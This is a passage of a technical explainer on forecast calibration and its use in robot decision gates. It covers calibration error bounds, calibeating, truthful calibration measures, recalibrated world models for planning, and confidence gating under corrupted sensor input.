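The last step removes the assumption that the forecaster knows the opponent's strategy. Both players have finitely many strategies, so von Neumann's minimax theorem applies. If every strategy of the opponent has a reply that keeps the expected error low, then one randomised strategy keeps it equally low against all of them. The argument proves that this strategy exists but does not give a practical way to compute it. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) describes an older grid method that has the same two error terms and takes little computation.

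For a million rounds, m is 100, so the forecaster announces whole percentages. Each error term is then 10,000, or 0.01 per round. For 100 rounds the same rate gives about 0.22 per round, which is twice the error in the robot's log.

### How far the exponent can move

The exponent 2/3 stood for more than two decades, until Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024) lowered it in *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration*. They used a game played on a row of n cells. The first player points at an empty cell, and the second writes a plus or a minus in it. Before writing, the second player may erase any minuses to the left of that cell and any pluses to its right. The first player tries to maximize the number of signs left at the end, and the second tries to minimize it.

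In forecasting terms, each cell is a narrow range of probabilities, and each sign shows the direction of the leftover error in that range. Erasing a sign corresponds to using a later round to offset old error, as in the coin-toss example. Dagan and colleagues proved that if the second player can keep the number of surviving signs to at most n^(1−ε) after n rounds, then some forecaster has a calibration error of at most about T^(2/3−ε/18). They also proved that a positive ε exists, but did not calculate one.

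Two papers from 2026 supplied the missing algorithm and an explicit exponent. In July, Zhang replaced the minimax step with an explicit algorithm whose running time grows roughly as T^(7/2) log T. Complexity theory counts that as efficient, but a million rounds would take about 2 × 10^22 steps, or some 600,000 years on a processor doing a billion steps a second. In October, Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, found a better strategy for the second player, with ε of about 0.034, and a tighter translation. The resulting exponent, 0.662942288, is the first explicit one below 2/3. Their proof again uses the minimax theorem, so it gives no practical algorithm. The bound also includes a constant above 10^20, which makes it uninformative for a game of a million rounds, since the calibration error can never exceed T.

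Researchers improve lower bounds on calibration error by designing opponents that force more of it. An opponent who flips a fair coin already forces an error of order √T, because the number of 1s differs from T/2 by about that much. Forcing more is difficult because the forecaster can often cancel earlier errors in later rounds. Qiao and Valiant found two ways to prevent this. Once the error is large, the opponent can repeat a single outcome until the end, which preserves at least half of the error. The opponent can also shift the chance of a 1 so that reusing an old forecast would increase its error. If 1s have come up too often when the forecaster announced 0.5, the opponent raises the chance to 0.75, so that announcing 0.5 again would add to the surplus. Together, these strategies gave a lower bound of T^0.528.

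Dagan and colleagues raised this to T^0.54389, which is still the best lower bound. Their adversary fixes the outcomes without seeing any forecasts, so even an environment that doesn't react to the robot can force this much calibration error.

| Result | Total error | Average over a million rounds, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic forecaster, simple opponent | at least T/2 | 0.5 |
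| Classical guarantee | T^(2/3) | 0.0100 |
| Guarantee of Dai and Fishelson | T^0.66294 | 0.0095 |
| Lower bound of Dagan and colleagues | T^0.54389 | 0.0018 |
| Lower bound from fair coin flips | T^(1/2) | 0.0010 |

The true exponent is between 0.544 and 0.663. The difference hardly matters to an operator, because an average error of one percentage point is already small compared with the 20 points by which the robot was overconfident at 0.9.

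### Smooth calibration

Part of the difficulty comes from the measure. Like ECE, the ordinary calibration error can jump after a tiny change in the forecasts. The smooth calibration error avoids this. With p_t as the forecast and x_t as the outcome in round t, it is

the largest value of Σ f(p_t) × (x_t − p_t),

where f can be any function with values between −1 and 1 that never changes faster than its argument. Such a function can single out a region where the forecasts are too high or too low. It can't give very different weights to neighbouring forecasts, so a miss at 0.499 and an opposite miss at 0.501 nearly cancel. (SmoothECE is a different formula with a similar purpose.)

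Switching to the smooth error lets a forecaster defeat the simple opponent without randomising. If the forecaster alternates between 0.499 and 0.501, the opponent answers with 1 and 0 in turn. The ordinary error is then 0.501 per round, but the smooth error is at most about 0.0005 per round, because f can differ by no more than 0.002 between the two forecasts.

*A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) cites a deterministic forecasting method from 2025. For any sequence of T outcomes, the total change needed to make its forecasts perfectly calibrated is at most 2√T + 1, which is about 0.002 per round over a million rounds. In November 2026, Ji and Gu proved that no forecaster can improve on √T by more than a constant factor; the best earlier lower bound was T^(1/3). GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, developed part of the proof under their guidance.

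Fair coin flips don't prove this directly, although they do for the ordinary error, because the forecaster can use later forecasts to offset an earlier imbalance. After a surplus of 1s, it announces slightly more than 0.5, which gradually offsets the surplus. Each false forecast of 0.5 + d adds only about d² to the smooth measure, so many small corrections add very little error.

Ji and Gu's opponent penalizes steering by moving the chance of a 1 along with the surplus S, the number of 1s so far minus the sum of the forecasts. It sets the chance to 1/2 + S/(4r), where r = √T/3. For a million rounds, r is about 333, so a surplus of 100 raises the chance to 0.575. To reduce that surplus, the forecaster must announce more than 0.575. After a deficit, it must announce less than a chance already below 1/2. Its forecasts therefore become too extreme on both sides, which the function f(p) = 1/2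 − p detects. If the forecaster doesn't steer, S drifts until it reaches r or −r, and from then on the opponent repeats the outcome that keeps it there. Either way, the expected smooth error is at least 9√T/155, or about 58 over a million rounds.

### Calibrated forecasts that carry no information

All these guarantees cover only calibration, and even the constant forecast of 0.59 was calibrated on the robot's log. A forecaster with no expertise can pass a calibration test on any sequence, so Foster and Hart (2022) conclude in *Calibeating* that the Brier score is the better test of expertise.

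They then ask whether a forecaster can gain calibration without losing its expertise. They write the Brier score as the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score. The calibration score is the reliability term in the decomposition of the robot's Brier score. The refinement score is the average variance of the outcomes among cases with the same forecast, so it doesn't depend on which number labels each group. For the robot's log, the calibration score is 0.020 and the refinement score is 0.219. Lowering the 0.9 forecasts to 0.7 reduced the calibration score to zero, but choosing that correction required hindsight.

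Calibeating achieves nearly the same online. Whenever the original predictor gives a value, calibeating outputs the success rate on all earlier rounds with that value. If 28 of the first 40 grasps at 0.9 held, the next forecast of 0.9 becomes 0.70. Foster and Hart proved that, for any sequence of outcomes and forecasts, the new Brier score is lower than the original by the original calibration score, up to a term that vanishes over time.

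The size of that term follows from a standard identity. Suppose a forecast value has come up n times, and let e_i be the gap between its i-th outcome and the average of the outcomes before it. The sum of squared deviations from the final average is Σ (1 − 1/i)e_i², while the total squared error of the online forecasts is Σ e_i². The excess is Σ e_i²/i, which is at most 1 + ln n. With three forecast values and a million grasps, the total excess is at most about 41, or 0.00004 per grasp. The excess grows with the number of distinct values, so a predictor that rarely repeats a value would have to round its output first.

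The corrected forecasts may not be calibrated, but Foster and Hart give a second, randomised procedure that is calibrated and still has a Brier score no worse than the original forecasts' refinement score, up to a vanishing term. They also extend the result to several forecasters, so a robot with two predictors could match or beat the refinement score of each.

Calibeating preserves the information in a predictor's forecasts but cannot add any. If the predictor outputs 0.59 for every grasp, calibeating returns about 0.59 every time.

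### Short runs and particular kinds of case

A total calibration error of 10,000 over a million rounds averages only 0.01 per round, but the bound doesn't limit when the error occurs. A forecaster could predict a 0.9 chance of success for 11,000 consecutive grasps that all slip, which is eleven days of failures at 1,000 grasps a day. This would add 9,900 to the calibration error, which is still within the bound.

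The running averages in calibeating have the same weakness. Suppose 700 of the first 1,000 grasps forecast at 0.9 held. A drop loses three minutes and a call takes one, so the gate allows a lift whenever the forecast is above two thirds. Dust then lowers the success rate to 50%. The running average takes another 200 grasps to fall to two thirds, and lifting those items loses 100 more minutes than deferring them would have.

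Once the gate starts deferring, the robot is outside the theory altogether, because the game reveals the outcome of every round and the robot's feedback is censored. (Adaptive conformal inference, a method that robots can use to decide when to ask for help, also has a long-run guarantee, but for set coverage.)

Averages can also hide differences between kinds of case, such as dry boxes and wet bottles, just as pooling hid the errors of two robots. Dawid had already proposed a stricter test, which compares forecasts with outcomes on any subset of days, as long as each day is chosen before its outcome is known. For example, one could check only the days after rainy days. *Any Inspection is Manipulable* proves that a forecaster can pass every test in a countable list at once, and Vovk and Shafer extend this to statistical tests beyond calibration.

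An operator could require calibration for boxes and bottles separately, but would have to name the groups in advance. An unforeseen group, such as a new package shape, gets no protection until someone adds it. Vovk and Shafer warn that combining too many tests makes the method less useful in practice, because each violation then takes longer to detect.

### Scores that reward misreporting

A forecaster can sometimes lower its calibration error by announcing probabilities it knows to be wrong. In *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues call a measure truthful if a forecaster who knows the true chances minimizes its expected penalty, at least approximately, by announcing them, and the ordinary calibration error does not meet this definition.

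Qiao and Valiant's example also applies to the robot. Suppose it handles 100 wet bottles, each with a 50% chance of slipping, then 100 dry boxes that never slip, then 100 oily jars that always slip. An honest forecaster gives the probability of a successful grip as 0.5 for the bottles, 1 for the boxes and 0 for the jars. If only 44 bottles hold, its calibration error is 6. A dishonest forecaster can eliminate this error by continuing to forecast 0.5 for the first 12 boxes, which makes 56 successes in 112 attempts at that forecast. If the robot calls a worker whenever the forecast is below 0.9, this causes 12 unnecessary calls.

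The incentive can be large. Qiao and Valiant also consider a sequence in which the chance of a 1 rises in equal steps. Over a million rounds, the chance would be 1% for the first 10,000, 2% for the next 10,000, and so on up to 100%. Honest forecasts have an expected calibration error of about 3,100. Forecasting 0.505 every time has an expected error of about 330, but is useless to a gate. A predictor trained on its calibration error alone would be pushed towards the constant forecast.

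Forecasts can have a low smooth error and still be unsafe for a gate. The forecaster that alternates between 0.499 and 0.501 has a smooth error of almost zero. If a drop loses two minutes and a call takes one, the gate's threshold is 0.5, and with these forecasts it lifts every item that will slip and defers every item that would have held. It loses an average of 1.5 minutes per item, while always lifting or always deferring would lose 1 minute.

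Decision-based measures address this by bounding what a decision-maker can lose. U-calibration compares the forecaster's score with that of the best constant forecast, and takes the worst case over all proper scoring rules. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025) proposes a related measure, the step calibration error. It sums outcome minus forecast over all rounds where the forecast is at or below a cut-off, then takes the largest absolute sum over all cut-offs. In the alternating example, a cut-off of 0.499 gives a sum of about T/4, so the measure detects the problem.

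Qiao and Zhao give an algorithm that keeps the expected step calibration error to about √(T log T) against any opponent, or roughly 0.004 per round over a million rounds. Up to a constant factor, this limits how much more a gate can lose than the better of two fixed policies, always acting and always deferring. This holds however large the losses from errors and deferrals are. Over a long run, a low step calibration error rules out failures like that of the robot in the log, which lost 200 minutes when always deferring would have lost 100.

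However, protecting decisions conflicts with rewarding honest forecasts. Qiao and Zhao proved that a calibration measure cannot be truthful in general if it bounds every decision-maker's loss and also gives a low error to forecasts of 0.5 for fair coin flips. A gate's action changes abruptly at its threshold, so a measure that protects the gate must be able to change abruptly too. A forecaster can then lower its measured error by moving its forecasts to the favourable side of a jump.

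They fix this by calculating the step calibration error on a random half of the rounds. Each box the dishonest robot forecasts at 0.5 now adds random error, because the scorer may or may not include it, while a box honestly forecast at 1 adds none. When the outcomes are independent, honest forecasting comes within a constant factor of the best possible score. A similar result holds for dependent outcomes if the true chances vary with some random noise, which is plausible for a robot whose camera images differ slightly from one grasp to the next.

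## Robots that plan with learned models

The bin-picking robot predicts only whether a grasp will hold, but a robot that plans several moves ahead must predict how its actions will change its state. It does this with a learned world model, also called a dynamics model. The model takes the current state, such as the positions and speeds of the robot's joints, and a possible action, and outputs a probability distribution over the next state. Learning such a model and using it to choose actions is called model-based reinforcement learning.

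Many of these robots plan by model predictive control, which repeats four steps:

1. The planner generates many candidate sequences of actions.
2. It runs each sequence through the model, feeding each predicted state back in to predict the one after it.
3. It scores each sequence by its total predicted reward, averaged over several samples if the model is probabilistic.
4. The robot executes the first action of the best sequence, observes the real result and plans again.

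Some planners execute several actions before planning again, as in *Back on Track* (2026).

### How overconfidence misleads a planner

Suppose a delivery robot can take a long route worth 8 points, or a short one worth 10 points if the robot gets through and −40 if it hits something. With a true collision risk of 10%, the short route is worth 5 points on average. If the robot's learned model estimates the risk at 1%, the calculated average is 9.5, so the planner chooses the short route every time.

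Searching over many plans makes this worse. If 100 plans are equally good and the model's scoring errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the top-scoring plan is overrated by about 2.5 points on average. The search therefore favours states that the model wrongly predicts to be good. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy (a rule for choosing actions) above another that performs better in the real environment. It proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large, but derives a planning horizon within which a planner can avoid a weaker form of the problem.

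A calibrated model helps because its forecasts are spread widely enough to include the bad outcomes, which then lower a risky plan's average score. According to *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (2026), the main role of uncertainty in several well-known planners is to guard against model errors. *Back on Track* also guards against these errors by steering its search towards actions like those in its recorded data, which reduces the exploitation of errors but doesn't eliminate it. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) allows for them by treating an action as a contender if its predicted value is within twice the model's error of the best action's value, since errors in opposite directions could reverse the order of the two.

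Learned models can become extremely overconfident when they predict far ahead. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) reports that the average errors of four robotic world models were roughly 10 to 10,000 times the noise level the models predicted. The method under test discards that noise estimate, but a planner that relied on it would treat almost every prediction as certain.

### Recalibration inside the learning loop

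In *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues added a recalibration step to the learning loop. For a continuous quantity such as a joint's speed, calibration means that the real value falls below the forecast's 90th percentile 90% of the time, and likewise for every other percentile.

After each round of acting, the agent divides its recorded transitions into a training set and a calibration set. It retrains the model on the first and fits a correction on the second. If only 75% of real values fall below the predicted 90th percentile, the correction relabels that point as the 75th percentile. The planner uses the corrected forecasts in the next round, and the new data go into the next retraining and correction.

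Malik and colleagues proved that, with a finite number of states, a model calibrated on the states a policy visits gives the correct average value of that policy over those states. A planner has to compare policies it hasn't yet run and choose an action in one particular state, so the theorem doesn't guarantee better plans.

The experiments tested this. In four tasks built from real datasets, an agent repeatedly chose one of several options and saw only that option's reward. In a fifth, it ordered perishable stock for the 100 best-selling items of a supermarket chain in Ecuador, using 5,000 random five-day plans for each decision.

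| Task | Measure | Uncorrected | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | Reward (optimum 3,122) | 1,429 | 1,676 |
| Covertype | Reward (optimum 1,200) | 558 | 678 |
| Adult | Reward (optimum 1,200) | 131 | 199 |
| Census | Reward (optimum 1,200) | 208 | 604 |
| Supermarket | Units wasted or out of stock | 20,506 | 16,793 |

The error ranges overlap for Mushroom but not for the other three datasets. On two artificial tasks, one of which matched the model's assumptions exactly, recalibration made almost no difference. In the supermarket, the uncorrected planner ordered too little. Recalibration more than doubled the waste, from 3,148 to 7,466 units, but cut the shortages from 17,358 to 9,327. A simple rule of stocking 1.5 times the expected demand did worse than both planners, with 25,516 units wasted or short.

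The best-known result comes from HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The main baseline was a 2018 planner by Chua and colleagues that uses an ensemble of neural networks, each of which predicts a mean and a variance. Malik and colleagues added a correction for each dimension of the state and refitted it after every trial. They also compared both planners with Soft Actor-Critic, which learns without a world model. The recalibrated planner came close to the best achievable reward after about 180,000 steps and needed 50% fewer samples than the previous leading method.

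The learning curves average 10 trials but plot the highest reward reached so far, so they would not show a later drop in performance. On Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, the corrected and uncorrected forecasts differed mainly early in training, when data were scarce. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that an uncalibrated model can still plan well if it ranks the actions correctly.

### What later work confirms and limits

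*HopCast* (Shahid and Fleming, 2025) tested whether better calibration over many steps improves planning. Its method corrects each prediction using the model's past errors in similar situations. Across five simulated physical systems at three noise levels, the method's average calibration error was 0.046, compared with 0.075 for the best ensemble method. But when used in Chua and colleagues' planner, it earned a reward of 7,170 on HalfCheetah, against a published 7,100 for the ensemble, and the ensemble did slightly better on two of the other three tasks.

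Larger differences in calibration may matter more. Of two cruder ways to carry the ensemble's uncertainty forward, one had a calibration error of 0.21 on the physical systems and a HalfCheetah reward of 5,700, while the other had an error of 0.68 and a reward of 200. This fits Malik and colleagues' argument, but the errors and rewards were measured on different systems, and the methods also differ in other ways.

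A model can be calibrated about the next state while its uncertainty remains a poor warning of danger. *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) simulated a robot crossing an arena with fixed and moving obstacles. All four world models passed a calibration test, yet when the planner penalised plans on which the model was uncertain, the collision rate rose from 26% to 34%. Each rate has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the rise is not conclusive, but the penalty did not help. A small network trained on past collisions cut the rate to 14%.

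According to Wang, moving obstacles are easy to predict once the robot has seen them, so the model was confident near them and the penalty pushed the robot towards predictable but dangerous places. Model uncertainty predicted collisions with an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.97 for the network trained on collisions. Wang limits the finding to settings where the robot sees only part of the environment and small errors have abrupt consequences.

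### Why optimistic exploration assumes calibration

An agent that is still learning has a reason to enter states that its model predicts poorly, because the best policy may pass through them. An agent that explores by optimism chooses the policy that would do best in the most favourable environment consistent with its data.

*Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2020) made this practical for neural networks. Its planner has imaginary controls that can move the next state anywhere within μ ± βσ, where μ is the predicted next state, σ is the uncertainty due to limited data and β is a factor that widens the interval. The planner searches for the best combination of real and imaginary actions, and the robot executes only the real ones.

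Their guarantee requires that, with high probability, the true next state (before random noise) lies within μ ± βσ for every state, action and round of learning at once. They call such a model calibrated, but this condition differs from matching stated and observed frequencies. Overly wide intervals satisfy it but slow learning.

The guarantee depends on the true environment being among those the agent considers possible. If it is, the optimistic plan's predicted value is at least as high as the best policy's true value, so the agent's loss compared with the best policy is at most the gap between the value it predicted and the value it obtained. A large gap can arise only where the intervals are wide, and visiting those states yields the data that narrow them.

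Without the condition, the agent can stay wrong indefinitely. Suppose action A reliably earns 5 points and action B earns 8, but the model predicts 3 for B. With an interval of ±6, the upper bound for B is 9, so the agent tries it and learns its true value. With an overconfident interval of ±1, the upper bound is 4, so the agent never tries B, never gets the data that would correct the model, and loses 3 points every time. Overrating B would be less harmful, because the agent would try it and correct the estimate.

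Curi and colleagues proved that the average loss shrinks towards zero for Gaussian processes, a type of statistical model, but they did not prove this for neural networks. Their bound grows exponentially with the length of an episode. In their experiments with neural networks, only the optimistic agent reliably swung up a pendulum when effort carried the highest penalty. On two robot-arm tasks with simpler rewards, the optimistic agent had no advantage.

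They suggest recalibrating neural networks to meet the condition, and cite Malik and colleagues for the one-step forecasts their planner needs. But recalibration makes predicted and observed frequencies match on average over the recorded data, which is weaker than a bound that holds at every state and action. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) calls it an open question how to get a provably calibrated model, especially under distribution shift, and uses an ensemble as a heuristic. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tunes its ensemble to minimise expected calibration error (ECE). Newer guarantees, such as that in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), still assume calibration, and *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) warns that without calibration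 a model's uncertainty "does not provably guide exploration".

### A judge that chooses between two policies

World action models combine a network that predicts video with one that produces the robot's actions. *Calibrating World Action Models* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) adds a small component, called the judge, to such models. Before each short chunk of actions, the judge uses the model's internal features to produce a calibrated estimate of the chance that the robot will complete the task if it continues with the base policy.

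Li and colleagues trained the judge only on whether attempts succeeded. They used temporal-difference learning, in which estimates from later in an attempt help set the targets for earlier steps. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) had already used this approach to calibrate success forecasts for robots. Li and colleagues also split the training scenes in two and took the targets for each half from a predictor trained on the other, so that overfitting to a scene could not distort that scene's targets. On 5,000 new attempts, the judge's ECE was 3.1%, compared with 8.7% without the split and 6.8% when the final outcome was the target for every step.

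When the judge's estimate falls below a threshold, a slower agent based on GPT-6 Astra takes over until the estimate recovers. Li and colleagues then train a copy of the action network, called the repaired policy, on the agent's successful recoveries, mixed with the base policy's own successes and its original training data. The robot can then work without the agent, because the judge routes low-confidence chunks to the repaired policy and the rest to the base policy.

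### The expected change from retraining

Retraining on recoveries can damage skills that the robot already has. Li and colleagues describe the trade-off with three quantities:

- p is the base policy's chance of success, as given by a calibrated judge.
- α is the share of the base policy's behaviour that survives retraining.
- c is the success rate of the behaviour learned from the recoveries.

They assume that the repaired policy succeeds with probability αp + (1 − α)c. Subtracting the base policy's p gives the expected change:

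αp + (1 − α)c − p = (1 − α)(c − p).

With α = 0.5 and c = 0.6, a state with p = 0.2 rises to 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, a gain of 0.20. A state with p = 0.9 falls to 0.45 + 0.3 = 0.75, a loss of 0.15. If the two states are equally common, always using the repaired policy gains 0.025 on average, while using it only when p is below c gains 0.10. This gate needs a calibrated p. If the judge's estimate for the first state were 0.7, the robot would stay with the base policy and miss the gain of 0.20.

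### The robot experiments

The main simulated test, RoboTwin 2.0, has 50 two-armed tasks, each run under normal and randomised conditions, for 100 combinations. The base policy, Fast-WAM, succeeded less than 40% of the time on 54 of them ("hard") and at least 75% of the time on 36 ("mastered"). The table gives success rates in percent.

| Who acts | Hard | Mastered | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 3.1 | 90.8 | 39.8 |
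| Repaired policy, always | 45.8 | 66.2 | 54.2 |
| Base or repaired, chosen by the judge | 42.4 | 90.4 | 63.4 |
| Base, with the agent taking 30% of chunks | 60.2 | 93.6 | 74.5 |
| Agent, always | 82.4 | 96.5 | 88.4 |

The judge kept most of the gain on hard combinations and avoided almost all the damage to mastered ones. Choosing the policy only once, at the start of each attempt, reduced the overall gain from 23.6 points to 18.0. The judge also helped select training data. When Li and colleagues replaced the recoveries with the same amount of data from attempts the agent made alone, overall success fell from 63.4% to 54.3%.

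They repeated the comparison on a physical robot arm, with 50 attempts at each of three tasks: sweeping up rubbish, tidying a table and stacking blocks. Average success rose from 44.0% to 68.7% with the repaired policy and the judge, and to 82.0% with the agent taking 30% of chunks. With LingBot-VA as the base policy, the corresponding rates were 50.7%, 73.3% and 86.0%. An increase of more than 20 points over 150 attempts is too large to be due to chance.

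### Does the law fit?

The simulated results provide a check on the law. Always using the repaired policy gained 42.7 points on the hard combinations and lost 24.6 on the mastered ones. Putting these changes and the base success rates into the formula gives 1 − α ≈ 0.77 and c ≈ 0.59. With those values, the law predicts an overall gain of 14.5 points, and the measured gain was 14.4. The match is weak evidence, though, because the two fitted groups contain 90 of the 100 combinations. For the other ten, the law predicts a gain of about 3 points and the published figures imply about 2.

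The fitted α conflicts with Li and colleagues' definition. In their proof, 1 − α is the share of recoveries in the training data, which was one quarter. With that value, the hard combinations could have gained at most 0.25 × (1 − 0.031), or 24 points, even if the learned behaviour never failed, yet they gained 42.7. The law may still describe the pattern of gains and losses, but an engineer can't use the data mixture to predict their size.

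The weak point is the assumed formula for the repaired policy's success. It would hold exactly if the policy used its old behaviour in a random share α of attempts and its new behaviour in the rest, and if the new behaviour worked equally well everywhere. A neural network can instead blend the two behaviours within a single movement, and a grasp halfway between two good ones may miss the object.

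The law also assumes that the judge is calibrated, but Li and colleagues measured its ECE only on attempts that the base policy carried out alone. The repaired policy may move objects into arrangements that the base policy would never have produced, and the judge's calibration in those scenes is unknown.

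## A robot's decision to act under corrupted sensor input

A robot's camera can drop frames, collect dust or slip out of position after the operators have set the gate. These faults can have three separate effects on the predictor. They can lower its accuracy, leave its confidence too high for the new accuracy, and make its confidence scores less reliable for ranking good predictions above bad ones.

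Suppose a bin-picking robot with a calibrated predictor faces 100 grasps. Dropping an item wastes 3 minutes and calling a worker takes 1, so the robot's gate allows a lift when the predictor's confidence that the grasp will hold is above two thirds. In each noisy row below, the number of grasps that would hold falls from 69 to 53.

| Sensor input | Grasps at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 | Would hold | Lifted | Dropped | Minutes lost | Minutes lost with the best new threshold |
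|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 40, 30, 30 | 36, 21, 12 | 70 | 13 | 69 | 69 |
| Noisy, confidence falls too | 20, 10, 70 | 18, 7, 28 | 30 | 5 | 85 | 85 |
| Noisy, confidence stays high | 40, 30, 30 | 30, 14, 9 | 70 | 26 | 108 | 90 |
| Noisy, ranking lost as well | 40, 30, 30 | 21, 16, 16 | 70 | 33 | 129 | 100 |

If confidence falls with accuracy, the old threshold is still best, and the robot loses time only because fewer grasps are worth attempting. If confidence stays high but still ranks grasps by their chance of success, a higher threshold that excludes the 0.7 group saves 18 minutes. If confidence no longer ranks them, no threshold is better than calling a worker every time.

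### Choosing a score and a threshold

Gaus and colleagues studied gates for robots that recognise what a person is doing from video or wearable sensors. They used three datasets.

| Dataset | Activities | Test cases | Accuracy | Accuracy at which confidence starts to rank errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGO4D | 7 | 1,875 | 63.5% | about 58% |
| iAssist | 8 | 6,514 | 96.5% | about 70% |
| GTEA | 20 | 1,954 | 46% | about 33% |

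Gaus and colleagues found the levels in the last column by training the same network on 5% to 70% of the training data, three times at each size. They measured the rank correlation between uncertainty and error, which is zero when uncertainty doesn't help identify the wrong predictions. A model passed if the correlation was reliably above zero in all three runs and varied little between them. Below the listed accuracies, the correlation was weak and changed from run to run. The levels are rough because each dataset had only five training sizes, and Gaus and colleagues don't expect them to carry over to other datasets.

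Four of the study's seven uncertainty scores come directly from the predicted probabilities, such as their entropy or the gap between the two most likely activities. Two come from running the network 30 times with some of its units randomly switched off, a method called Monte Carlo dropout, and one comes from averaging three separately trained networks. On EGO4D, the scores' rank correlations with error ranged from 0.264 to 0.300, a difference that changed few decisions when the robot acted on the same share of cases under each score.

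In a simulation based on EGO4D, where a robot had to go left, straight or right through a narrow passage, the threshold for acting mattered more than the choice of confidence score. As a looser threshold let the robot act more often, the collision rate rose from 0.072 to 0.352 and the average cost from 1.52 to 3.73. When the robot acted on 40% of cases, four different scores gave very similar collision rates. This contrast is partly due to the setup, since moving the threshold changes how often the robot acts, while the comparison of scores holds that constant.

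The simulation is also crude. It numbers the seven activities and converts each number to a direction by taking the remainder after dividing by three, so some wrong labels still produce the right manoeuvre. Collisions increased substantially when the fallback for a deferring robot was to drive straight on rather than wait.

### Fewer errors or fewer actions

For the noise tests, Gaus and colleagues set each gate to act on 80% of clean cases and then corrupted the input at five severities. They dropped 10% to 50% of the frames, added increasing amounts of random noise, or shuffled 10% to 50% of frame pairs. The table shows the results with half the frames dropped. The last column is calculated here from the study's accuracy and error figures.

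| Dataset | Accuracy | Baseline error | Error among executed actions | Rank correlation | Largest possible acted-on share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGO4D | 60.8% | 38.8% | 11.5% | 0.302 | 69% |
| iAssist | 93.5% | 3.47% | 0.10% | 0.368 | 94% |
| GTEA | not given | 56.0% | 56.0% | 0.278 | 100% |

When sensor input is corrupted, the error rate among executed actions can fall because the gate defers more often. In the bin-picking example, when confidence falls along with accuracy, the error rate among lifted items drops from 19% to 17%, but the robot loses 16 more minutes. These error rates can't be interpreted without the share of proposed actions the robot executes, which the study doesn't report for corrupted input.

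A formula from Rabanser and Papernot limits the share of cases a robot can act on at a given error rate. If a predictor is right in a fraction a of all cases, a gate that acts on a larger share c can be right in at most a/c of the cases it acts on, even with a perfect ranking. The predictor's accuracy on EGO4D is 60.8%, so acting on 80% of cases would leave an error of at least 24%. To reach an error of 11.5%, the gate could act on at most 0.608/0.885, or 69%, of cases.

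The gate probably acted on a far smaller share of cases. On clean EGO4D data, even the most confident tenth of predictions had an error of 19.9%, and the rank correlation was almost the same as under corruption. An error of 11.5% therefore suggests a share below one tenth. But average uncertainty rose only from 0.803 to 0.813, which is hard to reconcile with so many extra deferrals.

The threshold also seems inconsistent with the reported average uncertainty of 0.803 on clean cases. Gaus and colleagues give a threshold of 0.476, with 80% of clean cases below it. If uncertainty runs from 0 to 1, the average could be at most 0.8 × 0.476 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.58. Either the two figures use different scales or the gate acted on far fewer clean cases than intended.

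The iAssist result is more plausible because a gate could achieve it while still acting on most cases. However, its 3.47% baseline is close to the ungated error on clean data. Ungated error on the corrupted data was 6.5%, so the gate's benefit under corruption was larger than the published comparison suggests.

Gating did not reduce the error on GTEA, which suggests that the gate deferred almost nothing. Gaus and colleagues instead attribute the result to a model operating near the minimum competence for gating, but GTEA's accuracy was 13 points above its minimum, compared with less than 6 for EGO4D. The confidence ranking was also not much worse on GTEA. With p as the error rate, the rank correlation equals (AUROC − 0.5) × √(12p(1 − p)), which gives an AUROC of about 0.66 for GTEA and 0.68 for EGO4D. Deferring the least confident fifth of cases with such a ranking should cut the error by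 roughly 5 points.

Adding noise or shuffling frames changed average uncertainty by less than 0.8% on EGO4D. Gaus and colleagues suggest that the model reacts more to disrupted timing than to low-level noise, but shuffling also disrupts timing. Without accuracy figures for these two tests, we can't tell whether confidence stayed steady because the corruption did little harm or because the model failed to detect it.

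In *Confidence-Gated Vision-Only Heading Alignment for UAV–UGV Cooperative Systems*, Ahmari, Hemmati and colleagues (2026) used recordings of a drone and a ground vehicle to measure how often a confidence gate issued a new command. A fixed predictor estimates the relative heading, and the gate issues a command only if the vehicle looks large enough in the image and recent estimates agree. The gate issued new commands on 96% of frames with clean data and 1.6% with the strongest noise in the vehicle's image position.

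The average error on the few frames the gate accepted was 0.44°, compared with 0.75° when the system issued every estimate. But between those frames the system repeated its last accepted command, so the error of the commands in force was 3.2°. When the fallback instead moved the command part of the way towards each new estimate, that error fell to 0.50° with the same gate decisions.

### Unfamiliar activities

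Corrupted frames still show activities that the model was trained on. On EGO4D, the model was more confident about activities withheld from training than about familiar ones, and using uncertainty to detect the withheld ones gave an AUROC of only 0.35. The AUROC was 0.49 on iAssist and 0.42 on GTEA. When Gaus and colleagues withheld the rarest classes instead, the AUROC on EGO4D rose to 0.67, perhaps because those activities looked less like the familiar ones.

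A stricter threshold for accepting predictions can reduce errors if the designer knows how common unfamiliar cases have become. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tested this on CLINC, a set of user requests that includes some outside the system's scope. When out-of-scope requests made up 30% of the total, the share of accepted predictions that were correct fell to 75.3%. Adjusting the threshold for the exact new mix restored it to 93.5%, but the system then acted on only 45.5% of requests.

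### Confidence that stays too high

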